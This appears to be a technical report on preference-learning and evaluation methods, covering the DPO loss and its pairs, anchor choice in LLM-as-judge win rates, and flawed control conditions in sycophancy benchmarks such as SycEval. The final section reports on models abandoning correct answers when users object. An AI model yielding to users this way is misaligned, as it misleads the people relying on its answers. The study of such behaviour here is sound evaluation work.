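If two responses have rewards of 3 and 1, people choose the first 88% of the time. Rewards of 103 and 101 give the same percentage, so comparisons alone can't show whether both responses are excellent or both are terrible.

Developers used to train a separate reward model on the pairs and then use reinforcement learning to raise the chatbot's reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the reward model. It computes the reward from the chatbot's own probabilities:

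$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives response *y* to prompt *x*, and $\pi_{ref}$ is the same probability in a frozen copy from before training. The constant β controls how far the model may move from that copy. *Z*(*x*) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one reward from the other. Training then minimizes the loss

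$$L = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

If both responses open with the same sentence, that sentence also cancels out of the DPO loss. The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so the shared sentence contributes equally to both terms, and DPO won't train the model to write it or to avoid it.

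Multiplying both probabilities by the same factor also leaves the loss unchanged. Suppose the frozen model gives the chosen response a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1. If training changes these to 0.2 and 0.01, the ratio rises from 4 to 20 and the loss falls, although the model is now half as likely to give the chosen response. The total probability of other responses, which nobody has compared with anything, has risen from 0.5 to 0.79.

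Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, show that driving the rejected response's probability to zero is enough to minimize the loss. They propose replacing $\pi(y_l \mid x)$ with a mixture of the new and frozen models' probabilities. In the example, an even mixture can't fall below 0.05, so the loss can keep falling only if the chosen response becomes more likely.

### Accuracy or length

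The loss doesn't depend on what the two responses have in common, or on why people preferred one of them. Suppose people's reward for an answer is *a* times its accuracy plus *b* times its length. If the chosen answer is always one unit more accurate and one unit longer than the rejected one, the difference in reward is *a* + *b*, and we can't estimate *a* and *b* separately from the data. The table gives the predicted chance that people prefer the more accurate answer.

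| Reward | *a* | *b* | More accurate and longer | More accurate but shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 2 | 0 | 88% | 88% |
| Length only | 0 | 2 | 88% | 12% |
| Both equally | 1 | 1 | 88% | 50% |
| Accuracy, with a penalty for length | 3 | −1 | 88% | 98% |

All four rewards fit equally well when the more accurate answer is also longer, and collecting more of those pairs wouldn't help. Pairs in which the more accurate answer is shorter can distinguish the rewards, because the difference in reward is then *a* − *b*. If people prefer the more accurate answer 88% of the time in both kinds of pair, *a* + *b* and *a* − *b* both equal 2, so *a* is 2 and *b* is 0. Pairs of equal length would determine *a* but not *b*.

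Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, used conflicting pairs to find out how much length had influenced 51 lawyers. The lawyers compared legal documents that the researchers had prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to write at three levels of quality. They preferred the higher level 66.9% of the time, but the better documents were usually longer. The researchers then regenerated the worse document in some pairs to reverse which one was longer, and returning lawyers judged 300 of these comparisons.

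Yang and colleagues estimate that length was associated with about 66% of the original preference above chance. The estimate assumes that being longer helps the better document as much as being shorter hurts it. They caution that the figure doesn't necessarily reflect bias, since careful legal analysis may take more words.

Preference data can still favor longer responses when their length is limited but not matched. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on human preferences between answers from models told to stay under 50 words. One purpose of the limit was to control for length, but the fine-tuned models still became more verbose and more sycophantic. Answers under 50 words can differ a good deal in length, so longer ones may still have won more often.

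### How bad should the rejected response be?

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, varied the chosen and rejected responses separately. They took 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback and 4,603 from Open Assistant 2, both public datasets, and gave each prompt five responses, which a reward model ranked from best to worst. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on different pairings and measured its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which is the share of its answers that an AI judge prefers to a fixed opponent's. Before DPO, the model's win rate was 12.7%.

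| Chosen | Rejected | Win rate, UltraFeedback | Win rate, Open Assistant 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | High | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| Best | Medium | 34.2% | 19.3% |
| Best | Low | 34.5% | 19.2% |
| Best | Worst | 36.5% | 20.9% |
| High | Worst | 30.9% | 17.4% |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7% | 17.0% |
| Low | Worst | 25.8% | 15.2% |

On UltraFeedback, changing the rejected response moved the win rate by at most 2.9 points, while changing the chosen response moved it by up to 10.7. Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the chosen response matters most. The pattern is weaker on other tests. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, changing either response moved the score by at most 1.8 points. On TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, changing the rejected response moved the score by up to 3.6 points, and changing the chosen response moved it by up to 6.1.

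Improving the chosen response also widens the gap between it and the rejected one, so an experiment that varies only the chosen response can't separate the effect of quality from the effect of the gap. Pan and colleagues ran another experiment in which they kept the chosen responses identical and changed only the rejected ones. Widening the gap this way added only 0.8 to 1.4 points to the win rate, while improving the chosen responses and keeping the gap about the same added 7.1 to 8.7 points.

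In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that the rejected response had a much larger effect. They had each of four Llama and Mistral models write 200 responses per prompt, scored the responses with a reward model, and calculated the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for each prompt. They then took the responses with the lowest and highest rewards, plus those closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations on either side. They trained each model on all 21 pairings of these seven positions.

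The best results usually came from a rejected response two standard deviations below the mean. A follow-up with 400 responses per prompt on Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave these length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Rejected response | Chosen: highest reward | Chosen: 2 SD above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest reward | 42.0% | 39.4% |
| 2 SD below the mean | 49.1% | 50.7% |
| 1 SD below the mean | 48.3% | 48.4% |
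| Mean | 48.2% | 46.8% |
| 1 SD above the mean | 42.3% | 35.2% |
| 2 SD above the mean | 28.4% | – |

When the chosen response was the one with the highest reward, changing the rejected response moved the win rate by more than 20 points, but most of that movement came from the two ends of the table. Between the mean reward and two standard deviations below it, the win rate changed by less than a point, which agrees with Pan and colleagues' finding that the rejected response matters little. Near the top of the table, the chosen and rejected responses are so similar that the model has little to learn from, and Pan and colleagues predict that DPO will fail there.

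The results differ more for the rejected response. Pan and colleagues got their highest win rate with the worst response, while Xiao and colleagues lost 7 points by using the lowest-reward response instead of the one two standard deviations below the mean. But Pan and colleagues took the worst of five responses, and Xiao and colleagues took the worst of 400. If rewards follow a normal distribution, the lowest of five is on average about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of 400 is about 3 below. Xiao and colleagues suspect that training on such outliers leads to overfitting, because those pairs gave the lowest training loss but not the best win rate.

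As a shortcut, they also recommend rejecting the lowest-scoring of five random responses to approximate the one two standard deviations below the mean. By the same calculation, the lowest of five is closer to one standard deviation below. The shortcut still works, probably because the exact position hardly matters in that range.

The studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Whether the chosen or the rejected response matters more depends partly on how much the researchers varied each one, much as the instruction pair's share of the variance in deception probes depended on the range of pairs. An experiment could test the remaining disagreement by pairing Pan and colleagues' best responses with the worst of several hundred responses from the model in training.

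### A formula for the ideal rejected response

Some developers want the rejected response to be as bad as possible, and others want it to differ from the chosen one only in small details. In *Differential Information*, Won, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue that neither approach is right in general and derive a formula for the ideal distribution of rejected responses.

A result from Pan and colleagues gives a short way to reach it. Suppose the chosen responses come from a distribution $\pi_w$ and the rejected ones, independently, from $\pi_l$. The model that minimizes the DPO loss then satisfies

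$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{ref}(y)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y)}{\pi_l(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

The model becomes more likely to give responses that are more common among the chosen than among the rejected. Let $\pi^*$ be the model the developer wants to end up with. Setting $\pi = \pi^*$ and solving for the rejected responses gives

$$\pi_l(y) \propto \pi_w(y)\left(\frac{\pi_{ref}(y)}{\pi^*(y)}\right)^{\beta}.$$

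Won and colleagues assume that the chosen responses come from the reference model, so that $\pi_w = \pi_{ref}$. This is roughly true when developers have already fine-tuned that model on the chosen responses, which is common practice.

For example, suppose the reference model answers a question accurately half the time and the developer wants it to do so 80% of the time. With β = 1, the ideal rejected responses are accurate 20% of the time. With β = 0.1, a more typical setting, they are accurate about 47% of the time, only slightly less often than the chosen responses. The formula therefore requires some rejected answers to be accurate. If they were all inaccurate, the loss would push the model past the 80% target, toward never giving an inaccurate answer.

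The derivation also assumes that every possible response has a nonzero probability under each model and that the dataset is large enough to cover them all. With rates of 50% and 47%, a single prompt would need roughly 1,700 pairs for the difference to exceed two standard errors. Won and colleagues also assume a power-law relationship, in which the step from the rejected distribution to the reference model mirrors the step from the reference model to the target.

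They tested the theory on small artificial distributions that met these conditions, and DPO came closer to the target than four alternative methods did. This supports the mathematics, but a developer who knew $\pi^*$ well enough to use the formula would have little need for preference data. The formula also doesn't predict the best rejected response in the experiments above, where the researchers selected the chosen responses for high reward. Its more general version, which keeps $\pi_w$, shows that the ideal rejected response depends on both the chosen responses and the target.

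### Scores that depend on the pairs

Researchers also use preference pairs to test models, by checking how often a model scores the chosen response above the rejected one. Li (2026), in *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable*, writes the quantity that such a test estimates as

$$A_M(P) = \Pr_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-) \sim P}\big[S_M(x, y^+) > S_M(x, y^-)\big],$$

where $S_M$ is the score that model *M* gives a response, $y^+$ and $y^-$ are the chosen and rejected responses, and *P* is the distribution of pairs. *P* is part of the definition, as the distribution of corrupted prompts was in the estimand for circuits.

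Li tested eight Qwen2.5 models on 5,120 pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, scoring each response by its average log-probability per token. Agreement ranged from 61% for the smallest model to 77% for the largest instruction-tuned one. It was high on pairs about code and lower on pairs about safety, refusals and adversarial cases. Li concludes that agreement reflects the combination of model, scoring rule and set of pairs.

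The mix of pairs in a benchmark can change which model scores higher. Suppose one model agrees with the preference labels on 90% of code pairs and 50% of safety pairs, while another agrees on 75% of each. If the benchmark is 80% code pairs and 20% safety pairs, the first model scores 82% and the second scores 75%. If those proportions are reversed, the first model's score falls to 58%, while the second's stays at 75%.

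The scoring rule can have a similar effect. With plain prompts, Li's 3-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model and the 7-billion-parameter base model were almost tied, at 72.3% and 72.6%. When Li formatted the prompts as chats, the smaller model led 77.2% to 73.2%.

RewardBench's subsets differ in their prompts and chosen responses as well as their rejected ones, so Li's results don't isolate the effect of the rejected response. A direct test would change only the rejected responses.

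Benchmark designers also decide how close in quality the two responses may be. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which studies how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, ten people judged the same pairs twice, three days apart. They preferred the same response both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons, including 73.9% of those where they had at first called one response much better and 58.6% of those where they had called it slightly better. The researchers tested models only on the clear preferences, which makes the labels more reliable, but the scores don't show how well a model handles close calls.

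### Two answers side by side or one at a time

Rating each answer on its own requires no rejected response, but the results can differ from those of a direct comparison. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) compared ratings from 1 to 7 with choices between pairs and found that they disagreed 60% of the time, for both human and AI annotators. Ties may account for some of this, since two answers can easily get the same rating. But people also judged the answers differently. They gave denser answers higher ratings when they saw answers one at a time, but preferred the more accurate answer when they saw both. In the accuracy and length example, this would be like changing *a* and *b* along with the question.

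The researchers then asked annotators to rate both answers side by side. These ratings disagreed with the individual ones in 58% of 500 comparisons, although both used the same scale. Seeing the other answer therefore seems to affect annotators' judgments, even when they rate the answers instead of choosing between them.

Yang and colleagues compared the two approaches with the same pool of lawyers. For each task, a lawyer either chose between pairs of documents or scored them against a detailed checklist. Lawyers favored the document of higher intended quality 66.9% of the time when choosing between pairs and 54.2% of the time when using the checklist, counting ties as half. Choosing also took less than half as long as scoring. But much of the advantage may come from lawyers preferring longer documents, so the length test applies here too. A checklist is also different from an overall rating,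 so a better checklist might have narrowed the gap.

*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest match between people and items. In this study, 15 experts both rated and compared Chinese paintings, with five experts for each of three categories. The experts agreed more when they compared paintings (0.795, where 1 is perfect agreement) than when they rated them (0.697). But comparisons gave only an order within each category, and the researchers needed the ratings to place the paintings on a common scale from 1 to 5. The Bradley-Terry formula discards this information about position on a scale when it subtracts one reward from the other.

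The results for paintings may not carry over to chatbots. Kirk and colleagues collected data that could be used to test this, since their 530 participants ranked conversations and also rated those same conversations from 0 to 100. Participants also stated how much they would pay for each model, a measure that *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) recommends because annotators often find it hard to put a number on quality.

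## The anchor model in win-rate evaluations

The DPO experiments measured success with AlpacaEval 2, which compares every model with the same fixed opponent, called an anchor model. A poor choice of anchor therefore affects every score in the ranking.

### One opponent instead of many

To rank models on open-ended requests, evaluators give all of them the same prompts, show a judge two answers at a time, and ask which is better. Comparing every pair of *M* models on *N* prompts takes *NM*(*M* − 1)/2 comparisons, while comparing one model, the anchor, with each of the others takes *N*(*M* − 1). With 22 models and 750 prompts, that is 173,250 comparisons for all pairs and 15,750 with an anchor. Adding another model takes 16,500 more comparisons for all pairs and 750 more with an anchor.

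Evaluators have chosen both weak and strong anchors. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes a website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models, and includes an automatic test that used the fairly weak GPT-3.5 Turbo as the anchor. AlpacaEval uses GPT-4 Turbo, which was one of the strongest models when it became the anchor. Fixed anchors are still common, and the evaluation toolkit *JudgeArena* (2026) supports four benchmarks that use them.

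Ranking models by their win rates against an anchor assumes that the judge's preferences are transitive, meaning that if it prefers A to the anchor and the anchor to B, it also prefers A to B. When A and B both beat the anchor, or both lose to it, the evaluator must also assume that the model with the higher win rate is better. The second assumption holds if every model has a single strength that determines its chances against any opponent, as in the Bradley-Terry model.

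Here is an invented case where it doesn't hold. Half of the prompts ask for code and half for creative writing. Anchor P is excellent at creative writing and anchor Q is excellent at coding, so systems A and B rarely beat P on the writing prompts or Q on the coding prompts.

| System | Code, against P | Writing, against P | Overall, against P | Code, against Q | Writing, against Q | Overall, against Q |
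|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 10% | 45% | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| B | 60% | 10% | 35% | 10% | 70% | 40% |

Model A ranks above model B with anchor P and below it with anchor Q, even though the judge has made no mistakes. Anchor P hides most of the difference between A and B in writing, so the ranking depends more on code. Anchor Q hides most of their difference in code, so the ranking depends more on writing.

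Systems can also swap places by chance. If an anchor wins nearly every comparison, A and B might have win rates of 3% and 2%, and a few lucky answers could reverse their order. More prompts would make up for this loss of information, but they wouldn't change the order in the table, because the table shows true win rates.

### Twenty-two anchors on the same prompts

*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the choice of anchor affects model rankings. Five open-weight judges each compared every pair of 22 models on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard-v2.0, for a total of 866,250 comparisons. Of the prompts, 500 are mostly technical and 250 ask for creative writing. The researchers then used each model in turn as the anchor and compared the resulting ranking with the ranking from all pairs and with the human ranking from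 Chatbot Arena.

They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which checks whether two rankings put each pair of models in the same order. If *C* pairs are in the same order and *D* pairs are in the opposite order, then without ties

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}.$$

A tau of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 means they agree on half the pairs, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, tau with the all-pairs ranking ranged from 0.957 when the anchor was Gemma 3 27B to 0.818 when it was OpenAI's o3, the strongest model in the group. Of the 231 pairs of models, 5 were ordered differently from the all-pairs ranking when Gemma was the anchor, and 21 when o3 was. Tau with the human ranking ranged from 0.581 with Qwen3 32B as the anchor to 0.324 with o3, which means the ranking from the best anchor matched the human ranking on about 79% of pairs and the ranking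 from the worst on about 66%.

The other judges gave similar results:

| Judge | Tau with all pairs: best anchor | Tau with all pairs: o3 | Tau with humans: best anchor | Tau with humans: o3 | Tau with humans: all-pairs ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.957 | 0.818 | 0.581 | 0.324 | 0.495 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.948 | 0.662 | 0.590 | 0.305 | 0.514 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.957 | 0.766 | 0.495 | 0.200 | 0.419 |
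| Qwen3 235B | 0.965 | 0.801 | 0.505 | 0.295 | 0.429 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.965 | 0.818 | 0.419 | 0.257 | 0.333 |

For all five judges, o3 was the worst anchor, both by agreement with the all-pairs ranking and by agreement with the human ranking. The best anchor is harder to identify. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, Qwen3 235B was the third-worst anchor by agreement with the all-pairs ranking but the second-best by agreement with the human ranking. The best anchor always agreed with the human ranking more than the all-pairs ranking did, but this comparison favors the anchors because the best of the 22 was chosen using the human ranking. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the average anchor had a tau of 0.480 with the human ranking, close to the all-pairs figure of 0.495. Avoiding a bad anchor therefore seems more important than finding the best one.

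Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that the choice of anchor matters about as much as the choice of judge. They compare the gap between the best and worst anchors with the gap between the best and worst judges. This isn't quite fair, since an extreme result is more likely among 22 anchors than among five judges. Standard deviations are less sensitive to this difference in numbers, and they support the conclusion. Tau with the human ranking had a standard deviation of 0.04 to 0.07 across anchors, depending on the judge, and about 0.07 across judges.

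In a smaller test on AlpacaEval, with 11 models, tau with the all-pairs ranking varied even more widely, from 0.600 when the anchor was Falcon 40B, an older open model, to 0.964 for the two best anchors. GPT-4 Turbo (Preview), which appears to be the benchmark's standard anchor, came second to last at 0.782.

Earlier results had suggested that using a single anchor was fairly safe. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) ranked 18 models with an early version of GPT-4 as the anchor in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*. On Arena-Hard prompts with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, tau with the human ranking was 0.817 using the anchor and 0.843 using all pairs. With GPT-4o as the judge, the anchor did slightly better (0.826 compared with 0.804). These results are consistent with the newer study, where the average anchor also came close to the all-pairs ranking.

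### Why the strongest model makes a poor anchor

With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts. When o3 is the anchor, those prompts show that it is strong but provide almost no information about how the other models rank. A very weak anchor also makes it hard to rank the other models, because nearly all of them beat it.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues measure this with an anchor's informativeness, which is how often two models get different verdicts against it on the same prompt. The judge gives one of five verdicts, from a clear loss (−2) to a clear win (2). If $v_{i,a}$ is the verdict for model *a* against the anchor on prompt *i*, the informativeness is

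$$I = \frac{1}{N\binom{M}{2}} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{a<b} \mathbb{1}[v_{i,a} \neq v_{i,b}],$$

where the last term is 1 if the verdicts differ and 0 if they are the same.

A simplified case with only wins and losses shows why a middling anchor works best. If 20 models face the anchor, there are 190 pairs of models to compare. When 10 models beat the anchor on a prompt, the verdicts differ for 10 × 10 = 100 pairs. When only one beats it, the verdicts differ for 19 pairs, and when none does, they differ for no pairs.

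In the experiment, informativeness was lowest for o3, at about 45%, and highest for o3 Mini, at 61%. Llama 4 Maverick, one of the weakest models, had the second-lowest figure, 51%. Differences in informativeness accounted for 59% of the variance in how well the anchors' rankings matched the all-pairs ranking.

The researchers then calculated how many prompts an evaluator needs to tell two models apart. If one model gets the better verdict on 55% of the prompts where their verdicts differ, detecting this 80% of the time with a one-sided test at the 5% level takes 617 such prompts. With o3 Mini as the anchor, the verdicts differ on only 61% of prompts, so the evaluator needs 617/0.61, or about 1,012 in total. With o3 as the anchor, it needs 1,372. Arena-Hard-v2.0 has only 750 prompts, so even its most informative anchor can't reliably separate models this close. The benchmark is large enough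 to detect a 60–40 split, which takes 251 prompts with o3 Mini and 341 with o3.

A test that also uses the size of each win needs fewer prompts. For the 55% case and an anchor of average informativeness, it lowered the requirement from 1,143 prompts to 930, which is still more than the benchmark has. Gao and colleagues also found that automatic rankings were much less accurate for closely matched models. This is a serious limitation for developers, who often want to compare two versions of the same model.

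Lost information may not fully explain o3's results. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues varied the number of prompts from 50 to 750, the average anchor's agreement with people improved until it nearly matched that of the all-pairs ranking at around 600 prompts, but o3's agreement stayed far lower. It might catch up with several thousand prompts. But the models that do best on the few prompts where o3 is beatable may not be the best on the rest, just as the best programmer in the invented example isn't the best writer. If so, more prompts of the same kind wouldn't help.

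### Real cycles and apparent ones

The most extreme failure of transitivity is a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. This can happen even if the judge is consistent on every prompt. Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of prompts about code, math and writing. From best to worst, the models rank A, B, C on code; B, C, A on math; and C, A, B on writing. A then beats B on code and writing, B beats C on code and math, and C beats A on math and writing. Each model wins two thirds of its comparisons with the next, and adding more prompts in the same proportions would not remove the cycle.

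In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) took groups of three models on AlpacaEval and measured the share of prompts on which the judge's preferences were not transitive. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the share ranged from 4.0% to 8.5% and was highest when all three models were about equally good. With the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, it was 21% to 23%.

Few of these cases were full cycles. The researchers treated a preference between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie, so they also counted cases where A ties with B, B ties with C, and A beats C. A judge that can't detect small differences will produce many such cases. Without the allowance for ties, the share fell below 3% for both judges.

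The rate of non-transitivity also depends on how researchers extract the judge's verdict. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) compared taking the judge's most likely verdict with averaging all its possible verdicts, weighted by their probabilities. When the judges explained their reasoning first, averaging reduced the share of non-transitive triplets from 2.6% to 0.7% for GPT-4o and from 23.4% to 4.0% for Llama-3.1-8B.

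Over the whole benchmark, Xu and colleagues found no cycles among their 20 models. They had shown the judge each pair of answers in both orders, twice per order, because judges often favor an answer for its position. When they used only one judgment per prompt, in a random order, a cycle appeared: Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, which beat Claude 3 Opus, which beat Qwen1.5-72B. Noise or position bias probably caused this cycle, since it disappeared with more careful judging.

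They did find milder inconsistencies. GPT-4 Turbo won 50% of the time against GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won 68% against Claude 3 Opus. The Bradley-Terry model therefore predicts that GPT-4 Turbo will also win 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so by a rough calculation chance could produce a gap of this size.

The rankings still depended heavily on the anchor. When each of the 20 models was used as the anchor in turn, only 20% of the models kept the same position in all 20 rankings. On average, any two rankings placed 61% of the models in the same position. Xu and colleagues attribute this to non-transitivity, but lost information would have a similar effect, since closely matched models can easily swap positions.

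Evaluators could use the bootstrap to test whether chance explains why rankings differ between anchors, by keeping the same anchor and resampling the prompts many times. If the rankings vary as much across these samples as they do between anchors, chance is a sufficient explanation. If they vary much less, the anchors themselves favor different models.

### Tournaments

Xu and colleagues recommend a round-robin tournament instead, in which every model is compared with every other and the Bradley-Terry model turns the results into one ranking. They compared this method with the use of AlpacaEval's usual anchor, taking the human ranking from Chatbot Arena as the standard. They also tested both methods with a correction for judges' preference for long answers.

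| Method | Tau with humans, no length correction | Tau with humans, length correction |
|---|---|---|
| One anchor | 0.632 | 0.821 |
| Round-robin tournament | 0.684 | 0.863 |

Correcting for length improved agreement with people much more than replacing the anchor with a tournament did. With neither change, the ranking of the twenty models differed from people's on 35 of the 190 pairs. The tournament alone reduced this to 30, and the length correction alone reduced it to 17. With both changes, 13 disagreements remained.

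For 20 models, a full tournament requires ten times as many comparisons as using a single anchor. A method called SWIM reduces this number by matching each new model with opponents close to its estimated strength. On a leaderboard of $M$ models, a new model needs about $\log_2 M$ opponents, or five when $M$ is 20. The resulting rankings were almost as accurate as those from the full tournament.

*Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for choosing the prompts as well as the opponents. It prioritizes prompts on which people are likely to clearly prefer one of the two models, and stops each match once the evidence for a winner is strong enough. A sorting algorithm determines which models to compare next. The method produced accurate rankings with about 7% to 22% of the full evaluation budget.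 However, sorting saves comparisons by inferring the order of many pairs from other results, so the method also relies on transitivity.

Even a full tournament's ranking depends on which models take part, because each model's win rate is an average over its opponents. In the invented example, A and B both win 37.5% of their comparisons if they face P and Q equally often. If the tournament includes two models like P and one like Q, A wins 40% and B about 37%. A tournament is still less sensitive than a single anchor to one unusual opponent.

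### Choosing an anchor, or doing without one

Don-Yehiya and colleagues advise against using an anchor when there is a practical alternative. With three models, comparing every pair takes three comparisons per prompt, the same number as comparing each model with an outside anchor. With more models, researchers may need only a few specific comparisons, such as a new method against a standard one and a cheaper version against the original, and can report those win rates without ranking all the models.

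If a full ranking is necessary but comparing every pair is impractical, the paper recommends using a mid-performing model as the anchor. Existing leaderboards can help rule out the strongest and weakest candidates, and a small trial can check the rest. With 10 prompts and at least three models, estimates of informativeness had a correlation of at least 0.86 with the full results. The evaluator should publish the anchor's informativeness along with the ranking.

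Which model falls in the middle of a ranking depends on the other models in it. In this experiment, o3 was too strong to be a good anchor, but it could be too weak for a group of models from late 2026. A benchmark that keeps the same anchor for years will become less informative as models improve, but changing the anchor makes new scores hard to compare with old ones.

Sometimes the question determines the anchor. A developer who wants to know whether an update is better than the current version should compare the two, even if one wins almost every time. Transitivity doesn't matter here because no third model is involved. It would matter if two candidate updates beat the current version 60% and 58% of the time and the developer used those win rates to rank them. To choose between the candidates, the developer should compare them with each other.

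## Control conditions in tests of misaligned behavior

To find out why a model misbehaves, researchers usually compare its behavior in a situation that might provoke the misbehavior with its behavior in a control condition that lacks the suspected cause. The control is difficult to write because changing one part of a prompt often changes something else too.

### A benchmark that changed two things at once

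Sycophancy is a model's tendency to yield to the user, for example by giving up a correct answer when the user objects. SycEval, a benchmark that Fanous and colleagues published in 2025, measures it with scripted objections. Early objections come with the question, and late ones follow the model's answer. Both kinds come in four strengths, from a bare objection to one with a claim of expertise, an invented justification and a fake citation. On math problems, models gave way to 61.75% of early objections and 56.52% of late ones, a gap SycEval attributed to timing. On medical questions, it found no significant difference between the two.

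Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, noticed that the two scripts also differ at the two lowest strengths of objection, where the early objections named an answer and the late ones did not. A user who objects after the model has answered can write "I think you are wrong are you sure?". Before the model has answered, there is nothing to object to, so the script has to propose an answer of its own.

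To separate the two differences, they wrote the missing condition, a late objection that names an answer. Their measure is the follow rate *Y*, the share of final answers that match the user's. The original comparison then splits into two parts:

$$Y_{early,\,named} - Y_{late,\,unnamed} = \underbrace{(Y_{late,\,named} - Y_{late,\,unnamed})}_{\text{naming}} + \underbrace{(Y_{early,\,named} - Y_{late,\,named})}_{\text{timing}}.$$

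They tested three small open models on multiple-choice questions, then ran two of them through SycEval's free-form procedure. The results below are in percentage points, and the first column is the sum of the other two.

| Model and task | Original comparison | Naming alone | Timing alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, multiple choice | +31.4 | +45.7 | −14.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | +15.8 | +48.9 | −33.1 |
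| Qwen3-4B, multiple choice | +34.3 | +14.1 | +20.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, free-form | +12.4 | +26.8 | −14.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, free-form | +20.8 | +15.1 | +5.7 (not significant) |

The original comparison makes early objections look more effective than later ones in all five cases. When both objections name an answer, the effect of timing reverses in three of the five cases. The five cases come from only three models, and the two cases without a reversal both come from Qwen3-4B.

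In the free-form results for Llama, naming an answer raised the follow rate by 49.5 points for bare objections and 47.5 points for those with a claim of expertise. At the two higher strengths, where SycEval's late objections already name an answer, the effect fell to a few points and was no longer significant, as expected if naming is responsible.

Part of the naming effect is built into the measure, since a model can't deliberately follow an answer that nobody has given it. The follow rate also counts good corrections. When Qwen3-4B had answered a multiple-choice question correctly, it gave up its answer 2.0% of the time when the user named no alternative and 1.0% of the time when the user named one. When it had answered wrongly, it switched 42.4% of the time if the user named the right answer and 13.8% of the time if the user named nothing. Naming therefore made this model accept more corrections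 without making it abandon correct answers more often. Naming made Qwen2.5-3B follow the user more in both cases, and the share of correct answers it gave up rose from 18.5% to 43.5%.

In the free-form test, even the new comparison changes the objection's wording as well as its timing. The late objection begins "I think the answer is", while the early one says "I have seen it claimed that the answer is". If models give more weight to the user's own opinion than to hearsay, the late objection has an advantage unrelated to its timing. Wording the early objection as the user's own opinion would test this.

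*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) includes controls for two explanations other than sycophancy. One prompt mentions an answer without endorsing it ("One of the listed options is..."), to test whether the model favors a letter merely because it was mentioned. Another asks for a final answer without expressing doubt, to test how often the model changes its answer just because someone asks twice.

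The audit shows that SycEval's comparison can't isolate timing in any model. It doesn't show that timing had the opposite effect in the original study. SycEval tested proprietary models, while Gupta, Jindal and colleagues tested open ones with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The published gap also combines all four strengths, and the scripts differ in naming at only two of them.

### Where the formatting instruction goes

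SycEval's objections end with an instruction to give the correct answer concisely, which makes the replies easier to grade. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues moved that instruction, word for word, from the objection to the original question. In the free-form test, Llama-3.1-8B then gave in to objections 5.1 percentage points less often. It abandoned 42.8% of its correct answers, down from 54.7%, while the rate at which it corrected wrong answers barely changed. Qwen3-4B's rate of giving in changed by only 0.7 points, and an equivalence test confirmed that any effect was negligible.

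On multiple-choice questions, moving a similar formatting instruction raised Qwen2.5-3B's rate of giving way by 19.0 points and lowered Qwen3-4B's by 7.8. The instruction's wording also changed slightly, and the researchers don't treat either shift as established on its own. But the two models answered the same 36 questions, and the difference between their shifts is significant (p = 0.0059). The placement of a formatting instruction in a benchmark could therefore make one model look more sycophantic than another.

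They recommend three checks for anyone who writes such a benchmark. The first is to compare the conditions to see whether only some of them name an answer. The second is to check which message contains each instruction, since the same wording can have a different effect in a different message. The third is to report separately how often models give up correct answers and how often they correct wrong ones, because a combined rate depends on how many questions the model initially got wrong.

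### Questions and assertions

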